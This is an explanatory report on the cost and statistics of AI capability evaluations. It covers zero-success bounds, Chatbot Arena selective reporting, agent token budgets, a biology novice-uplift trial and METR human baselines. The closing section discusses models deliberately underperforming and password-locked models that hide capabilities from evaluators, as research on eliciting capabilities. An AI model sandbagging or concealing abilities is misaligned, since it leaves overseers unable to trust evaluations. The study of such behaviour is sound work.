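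Tests for dangerous abilities often end with no successes. Zero successes in n tries limit how high the success rate can plausibly be, but they do not show that it is zero.

If the true chance of success on each try is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit is 1%. After ten, the exact formula gives about 26%, so the model could still succeed in one attempt out of four.

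A limit of 1% may not be reassuring either, if an attacker can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, 300 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The tries also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are not 300 independent attempts if the model fails a given task for the same reason every time. The limit holds only for the prompts, tools and token budget that the evaluator used. Enough tries under the same conditions can make 3/n as small as the evaluator likes, but they don't show what the model could do with a better prompt or further training.

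### Shorter benchmarks

Evaluators can also save money by asking fewer questions. HELM, a broad set of language tests that Stanford released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Perlitz and colleagues later found that 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At that ratio, the run would cost $500 to $1,000. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, gives every model a small test first and runs the full test only on the leading ones.

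tinyBenchmarks chooses its questions more carefully. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates from many past test-takers how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak ones. A small set of well-chosen questions can then stand in for the rest. tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from about 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

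This works when the models are far apart, because any reasonable sample of questions will put a strong model above a weak one. It works badly for the 3-point gap this section began with, because an error of 2% is most of that gap. A hundred questions also give little information about performance in one subject, and will probably miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand questions. The chosen questions may also suit the models that researchers used to choose them, and different questions may be hard for a new kind of model.

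Wang doubts the method more generally. When a model's answer to a question changes from run to run, one answer is weak evidence about either the model or the question, and Wang cites two earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly on language models. The reported savings are still good evidence that coarse rankings need little model use. For a close comparison, running the full benchmark with a paired test is safer and costs only a few hundred dollars.

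### Choosing the best of many scores

The statistics so far assume that developers report whatever score they get. A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score will look better than it should, even if every measurement is fair.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena turns these "battles" into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from which other models it beat. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. The study covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers.

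The team found that the Arena let some companies test unreleased versions privately and did not require them to publish every score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. OpenAI's models had received about 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The Arena had also stopped showing 205 models to users but officially listed only 47 as retired. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a fixed test drawn from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

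LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It made the fair objection that the training experiment did not measure a gain on the live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a set of 500 questions with an AI judge. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the study, but the two sides hardly disagree on this. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models alone, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models makes 38.6%.

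The main dispute is over how much private testing helps. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the study's simulation, disputes the simulated 100-point gain from testing 20 versions. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. Much of the difference comes from the assumed spread between versions. The best of 20 scores drawn from a bell curve is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is about 2.2 above. A 100-point gain from 20 versions therefore implies a standard deviation of over 50 points, while an 11-point gain from 50 versions implies one of about 5 points.

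LMArena is right that fresh votes correct a lucky score, but the correction takes time. LMArena quotes intervals of roughly ±20 and ±27 points for two submissions of an identical model. With errors of that size, the best of 27 equally good versions would start out 20 to 28 points too high. If the versions really differ, the gain is larger and fresh votes won't remove it. LMArena considers this a proper use of the benchmark, because it helps companies find their best model. But the company will have found the version that Arena voters like best, and a rival that could test only one or two versions had less chance to do so.

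Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since several Cohere employees co-wrote the study and Cohere competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena was defending its own product. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion* as a poster. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena had skipped the central point in its first public replies, that companies could test dozens of models and quietly drop the low scores. LMArena has since promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. It did not promise to publish every private score, which was the study's first recommendation.

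Outsiders could have done part of this study at almost no cost. About 2 million battle records were public, enough to count how often each company's models appeared. The team collected another 5,800 battles from the website by asking the anonymous models who they were and recording the answers, which is slow but doesn't require permission. Other parts depended on Cohere's position as a competitor, including the analysis of 43,000 battles with users' prompts and a trial in which the team submitted its own private versions. The scores of Meta's 27 versions would directly show how much selecting among them raised Meta's result, but only the Arena and Meta could release those scores.

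## What does it cost to measure what an agent can do?

Comparing two models on a question-and-answer benchmark is cheap because each answer takes only a few thousand tokens. An agent, which is a model working through a task inside a scaffold, can use tens of millions. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. The model usually rereads the whole transcript at each step, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has read about 5 million tokens in total.

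### What evaluators have paid

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. The average cost of putting one agent through an entire benchmark ranged from $13 to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that test because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000.

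These runs were fairly short, averaging about 115,000 tokens each (2.5 billion across all the logs), so the leaderboard's costs are a poor guide to the cost of testing agents on work that takes a person days.

The $40,000 also paid for only one run of each configuration. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight runs would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs matter because an agent's results vary from one run to the next. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task each time, its eight-run success rate would be below 2%. It must therefore be solving some tasks reliably and others only some of the time, and a single run can't distinguish between them.

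Mistakes are expensive too. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for after finding that one of their τ-bench scaffolds had real test items among its worked examples.

PaperBench is a longer test in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, running OpenAI's o1 model on it costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. An AI grader adds $1,320, and renting computers brings the total to roughly $9,500. Using o1 as the grader would raise the grading cost to about $16,600, about twice the cost of running the agent. A reduced version that checks only the code, without running it, costs about $4,200.

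### The scaffold changes both the bill and the score

The same task can cost very different amounts depending on the agent's configuration. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations, found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks. Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better result. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in one scaffold and $171 to run GPT-5 in another, and the scores differed by two percentage points.

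Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. Claude models did better in the first of those scaffolds and OpenAI's models in the second. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much this matters, using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a second collection of agent tests. They score the reliability of a ranking of models from 0 to 1:

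reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance from lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and S is the corresponding variance for scaffolds. R is the remaining noise. The evaluator chooses the number of tasks, t, and the number of scaffolds, s.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but doesn't change S/s. If M and S are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, most of which had only two or three scaffolds, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.1.

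This is much less of a problem for someone choosing a product. Hardy and colleagues found that the same benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, with a reliability of at least 0.93, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of between 0.15 and 0.84. An evaluator who wants to say that one model is better than another, whatever software surrounds it, has to pay to test them in more scaffolds.

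Some of the difference in scores between scaffolds comes from speed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, a generic one. With limits up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

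More than half of all failed attempts ended because they reached the time limit, though the share ranged from 18% in one scaffold to 68% in another. The standard limit may suit a buyer who needs the job done quickly, but when the aim is to measure what a model can do, it makes the same model look weaker in a slower scaffold.

### Why agent benchmarks are hard to shorten

Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten than question-and-answer benchmarks such as HELM. They usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each task requires a long run with noisy results. A shortened version also has to work for scaffolds developed after its tasks were chosen.

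*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses eight benchmarks to test a simple method, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solve a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half the agents succeed and close to zero when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a benchmark 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if all tasks cost the same. (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this to 2 to 3.5 times.) Across tests of new agents and new scaffolds, the best selection methods ranked at least 90% of pairs of agents correctly on average. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate, so a shortened benchmark can show which agent is ahead but is a poor guide to how much either can do.

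The method also requires five to ten agents to have run the full benchmark first, and it discards the hardest tasks. Discarding them is sensible for a leaderboard, but it removes the tasks needed to test whether a new model can do something that no earlier model could.

Bigger savings are possible when the question is narrower. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench, successive halving met its target for choosing an agent at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. This method tests all the candidates on a few tasks, drops the weaker ones and spends the remaining money on the rest. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a way to predict from the early steps of a run whether it will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop it. For ranking models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would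 raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and that careful allocation could cut costs by up to 83%.

These methods help decide which agent is better, but none makes it much cheaper to find the limits of what the best agent can do.

### What happens when the budget goes up

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular studied that question by letting agents run for longer. Each tested models released up to November 2025 on its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

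McFadyen and colleagues then tried this outside cybersecurity, with six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In only five of these, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the highest level in common use. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budget increases were of very different sizes.

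| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

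These figures are rough because the gains varied a lot between models, but they show that HealthBench and Terminal-Bench scores rose little for different reasons. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the token budget grew more than 600-fold, so extra tokens were of little use in this setup. Terminal-Bench scores rose little because the budget grew by only slightly more than a third, and they were still climbing quickly when the test stopped.

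More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. Past a certain point, starting several independent sessions worked better than extending one.

### Why a rising score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of attempts that succeed within a given number of tokens. The curve can't fall, because an attempt that has succeeded stays counted. At the cut-off, the evaluator records every unfinished attempt as a failure, although it might have succeeded with more tokens. The score is therefore a lower bound on the success rate with a larger token budget. If the curve was still rising just before the cut-off, some of the unfinished attempts would probably have succeeded soon after it.

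The slope at the cut-off gives a simple check:

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in the budget if it kept rising at the same rate. If the last doubling of the budget added 3 points, the slope is about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens.

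A flat curve doesn't establish an upper bound either, since a better scaffold might make it rise again. The lower bound also depends on how the evaluator counts success. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer submitted during an attempt was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, in some cases because a model had found the right answer and then changed it. The lower score is the relevant one for a user who can't recognise the right answer.

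### How long tasks use up the budget

A fixed token budget limits agents most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. For each task, it compares the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is roughly a power law, meaning that the tokens needed grow in proportion to a fixed power of the human time. AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

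AISI reports an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for the relationship between human time and tokens. Its examples fit this only if human time grows as tokens raised to that power, so a task that takes a person twice as long would need 2 to 2.7 times the tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning questions, where ten times the human time went with about 15 times the tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and hacking.

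The token budget therefore affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI estimated the time horizon for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the most capable models, it was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Anyone who tracks AI progress with a small fixed budget is likely to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

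### Working out the bill

Suppose an evaluator wants ten attempts at one hard task, with 30 million tokens per attempt. That is a realistic amount. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.2 million tokens per task on a chip-layout benchmark, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 34.5 million and scored lower. The table gives the cost at assumed prices of $4 and $20 per million tokens, and at a discounted price explained below.

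| Test | Total tokens | At $4 per million | At $20 per million | At $1.20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts at one task, 30 million tokens each | 300 million | $1,200 | $6,000 | $360 |
| Ten attempts at one week-long task, 1 billion tokens each | 10 billion | $40,000 | $200,000 | $12,000 |
| Ten attempts at each of twenty week-long tasks | 200 billion | $800,000 | $4 million | $240,000 |

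The first two prices leave out caching discounts. Most of an agent's tokens come from re-reading its own transcript, and companies often charge much less for text that the model has just processed, so the actual cost can be far lower. In the March study, which had a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. If the most expensive run used all 50 million tokens, AISI paid less than $1.20 per million. A newer or larger model could cost more.

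The estimate of a billion tokens for a week-long task is even less certain. In one of Epoch AI's tests, in which models rebuild existing software, a model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. But models have completed The Last Ones, which takes a person 20 hours, with a budget of 30 million tokens. At that rate, a 40-hour task would need only 60 million tokens, and ten attempts would cost $2,400 to $12,000 without discounts.

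With $50,000 to spend on model use at undiscounted prices, an outside group could test one model on 8 to 41 of the 30-million-token tasks, with ten attempts at each, or compare four models on 2 to 10 tasks. It might be able to afford a single week-long task. Twenty week-long tasks at a billion tokens per attempt would be far beyond its budget even with the discount, though a large foundation or a government could pay for them. Outside groups can buy this model use as long as the model is on the market.

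The group can spend less by choosing a claim that needs fewer attempts. To show that a model can do a task, it can stop at the first genuine success, which takes about three attempts on average if the model succeeds a third of the time. Failures cost more because a failed attempt often runs until its budget is gone. Limiting the plausible success rate to below 1% would take 300 straight failures, which would cost $36,000 to $180,000 for one task at 30 million tokens per attempt.

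### Will waiting make it affordable?

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that costs like these already shut out academics, journalists and even government institutes, leaving the companies that build the models to evaluate them. But the price of any particular capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score and cost about a third as much, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall in price per year.

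Epoch AI was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that recent progress depends on models writing at greater length, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. It also warns that its estimate may be too optimistic, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Both sides can be right, because testing the newest abilities can stay expensive even as testing last year's gets cheaper. At Epoch AI's rate, a $4 million test would cost $400,000 to $800,000 after one year and $40,000 to $160,000 after two. Meanwhile, newer models will be able to do longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI earlier estimated, using a small fixed budget, that time horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months, or grew nearly sixfold in a year. By the power law, tasks at the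 new limit would need about 6 to 13 times as many tokens. This crude calculation suggests that falling prices may do little more than offset the growth in tokens needed.

Cottier estimates in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation may cost millions of dollars a year. An evaluator who waits for the price to fall will get the result after the developer has decided whether to release the model. The same fall in price will also have given many more people access to the ability, including those whose misuse the test was meant to anticipate. Waiting does less harm for questions about method, such as whether a ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes, because evaluators can often answer them with an older model.

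Money can't remove all of the delay, because an evaluator can pay to run many attempts at once but each one still has to run from beginning to end. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models will soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, and that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, The Information reported. An outside tester who gets a week with a model before its launch couldn't finish even one attempt at a task that takes the model two weeks.

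## When are people or materials the expensive part?

To answer some evaluation questions, researchers have to recruit people, pay them and watch them work, however many tokens or how much time with the model they have. Whether AI help lets a novice do laboratory work they couldn't do before depends on the novice as well as the model. A claim that a model can do an eight-hour task depends on how long the task takes a skilled person.

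A model's score when working alone is a poor predictor of how well a person will do with its help. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on troubleshooting virus experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have used older models, but they probably also scored lower than those same models would have alone.

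### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of AI help in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

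The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Three of them counted towards the main result: keeping human cells growing, assembling DNA fragments into larger pieces, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Participants could use a fully equipped laboratory, but they got no protocols and had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled them, so the scientists who scored them didn't know which group each came from.

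Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

On individual tasks the AI group mostly did slightly better. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In DNA assembly the AI group did slightly worse, at 16% compared with 18%. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for that task, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

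### Why nine completions settle so little

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI help might therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three-quarters. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the count would have been five to four in favour of AI.

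Suppose AI really doubled the completion rate, from 4% to 8%. On average, about three people would finish without AI and six with it. Five or more would finish without AI about one time in five, and four or fewer would finish with it about one time in four. Both would happen together about one time in twenty, so a doubling looks unlikely, but the trial can't rule it out.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. The tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests suggested. By the formula for unpaired comparisons given earlier, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, and detecting an increase to 1.4 times that rate would take about 1,500.

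That smaller increase is roughly what the team estimated afterwards, when it pooled all five tasks in the trial, including pipetting and measuring RNA. On a typical task of this kind, AI help multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the steps aren't independent, because nobody reaches a later one without passing the earlier ones, and the team turned to the pooled analysis only after so few people had finished. Both problems weaken the evidence, though it still makes modest help with parts of the work more likely than no help. For these novices and models, the trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one.

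Asking experts to predict the results would have been cheaper, but their predictions were wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast 8% and 16%.

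### What METR learned from running it

METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, published five lessons from it, including that good staff were harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. It also took four people more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and run the sessions. Most of the cost is fixed, so giving the participants one more model to use adds little to it, but comparing models with each other would take more participants.

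The trial also took too long to repeat before every release. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and a developer typically releases a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. METR therefore suggests running a trial about every six months, using benchmarks for the releases in between, and using each trial to check that the benchmarks are still reliable. This schedule works only if the developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the weights.

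Safeguards also take months to build. METR wants developers to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed, because a developer without them would have to improvise or delay the release.

METR also warns that a trial can underestimate a model, because it measures the model and the user's skill together. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. More practice might help, though Hong and colleagues found that the heaviest users did no better at cell culture than the lightest. A group with better tools or months of experience might get more from the same model, so even a large trial that found no effect would not set an upper bound on how much the model could help other users.

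Many important trials will be much harder than this one. Biosecurity specialists worry about novices following established procedures, but also about teams of experts using AI to design something new. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and having fewer participants would worsen the problem of too few successes. Success is also harder to define. In the novice trial, a machine could compare a participant's DNA with the correct sequence, but a design that doesn't exist yet has no known correct answer. A successful design might also be dangerous, so the study would need stricter oversight. METR thinks such trials are feasible but wants researchers to start piloting study designs now.

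### Timing skilled people

Human baselines are a different kind of human study, one that measures how people do on the same tasks as the AI. METR's time horizon depends on them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR had professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

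For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. METR (2026) explains that it left failures out of the time estimates because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* objects that people had an incentive to drop tasks when they got stuck, and that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. If a task takes most people ten hours, its recorded time would come only from the few who finished within eight, so the task would look shorter than it is. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein says that survival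 analysis, a method from medical research, could use the failures, but only with more people per task.

The choice of people can matter even more. When METR timed work on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might take a maintainer half an hour to an hour and a half. Both figures are correct, but a claim that a model can do "eight hours of work" is much stronger if it means a maintainer's hours.

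Rein estimated that the baselines for METR's main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Creating the tasks cost more. But baselines, like token use, get more expensive as tasks get longer. Suppose an evaluator wants to time three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts fail after using the full 40 hours. At $100 an hour, the six attempts would cost $24,000, and baselines for twenty such tasks would cost $480,000.

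This probably explains much of why only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times in the updated test suite that METR (2026) reported in January. The other 26 had estimates. Adding long tasks still made the results more precise: the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and model runs, taking the human times as given, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

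Short problems are much cheaper to time. *Think Fast* used a web app to collect 733 attempts, 495 of them successful, from people its authors knew professionally. For long work, evaluators sometimes ask for estimates instead of timing people. According to The Decoder, METR did this for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. To estimate the human effort behind the improvements, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and agreement between two rough methods doesn't show that either is right.

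### Test material that somebody has to buy

Sometimes the material a model is tested on is scarce and expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws, known as zero-day vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said the company would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about these flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

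At those prices, twenty vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the biology trial. They might not stay useful for testing for long, because a responsible evaluator would want the software's maker to fix each flaw, and a published fix could end up in the next model's training data.

One frontier developer told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself. That would save the purchase price, but it would be a different test. Each model might find different flaws, which makes models hard to compare, and if a model found nothing, the software might have had no flaws to find. Bought vulnerabilities give every model the same targets, and the evaluator knows they are real.

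### Who is best placed to do this work?

Universities and non-profits are well suited to the parts of an evaluation that involve human participants. They have experience with ethics review and recruiting volunteers, and readers have more reason to trust a result when the people reporting it don't sell the model. An ethics board and a biosafety committee reviewed the biology trial, and the team registered its main outcome in advance.

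Developers' access to models, including unreleased ones, matters more here than their extra money, because a foundation could also afford $1.9 million. The participants in the biology trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and only the developer of a closed model can switch those off. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run the study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of three funders and had a seat on the advisory board, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

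An outside team with that kind of limited help from developers seems best for a trial of dangerous skills. Outsiders can measure human baselines without a developer's help, because the people being timed work without the model. They also don't need special permission to test how much a released model helps people with ordinary tasks.

Laboratory work also needs a suitable building. The novice trial used low-risk materials, so biosafety level 2, the standard for moderate-risk organisms, was enough. Studies with more dangerous organisms would need more secure facilities, which favours governments and the institutions that already have them. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether its findings about those companies' models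 are independent will depend on who controls the research and its publication.

### Results about last year's models

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly six months after the last session. Participants got access to the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in August 2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the paper came out.

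How much the delay matters depends on what the trial found. If AI had clearly helped novices in 2025, that would still be a warning in 2026, because newer models are unlikely to be less useful. A finding of little help goes out of date much faster. The completion rate without AI stays useful longest, since later researchers can use it to judge how hard the tasks are for a novice with only a search engine. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. That would be five people in a group of the same size, so a small effect would be just as hard to detect.

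Human baselines stay useful longer, because a new model doesn't change how long a task takes a person. METR can reuse the same times for every model it tests until the tasks become too easy. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Comparisons between people with and without AI are also getting harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower. When METR (2026) tried to update the result, some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI probably speeds up these people and tasks the most, so the small speedup in the new data is probably an underestimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged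 some from joining. It is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Higher pay may bring some developers back, but fewer of them will have recent practice at working without AI.

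## Why does it take deeper access to show what a model cannot do?

The access an evaluator needs to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous depends on who might misuse the model. Some attackers can be simulated fairly without the model's weights, while simulating others takes more than the weights. The common view is that evaluators always need the weights to show this, even if they have enough money for tokens, volunteers and laboratory time. That view rests on a sound observation that a model's success at a task is stronger evidence that it can do the task than a failure is that it can't.

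### From "it failed" to "it can't"

A genuine success proves that a model can do a task, even if the prompt was clumsy. A failure shows only that the model didn't do the task under the test conditions. To conclude that it can't, evaluators must also establish that their elicitation was at least as strong as a relevant attacker's would be and that the model was not underperforming.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French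 dictionary is not. If a reasonable prompt would work but the evaluator doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from them. An evaluator can therefore show that a model possesses a capability by finding one prompt that works, but has to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that the model lacks it.

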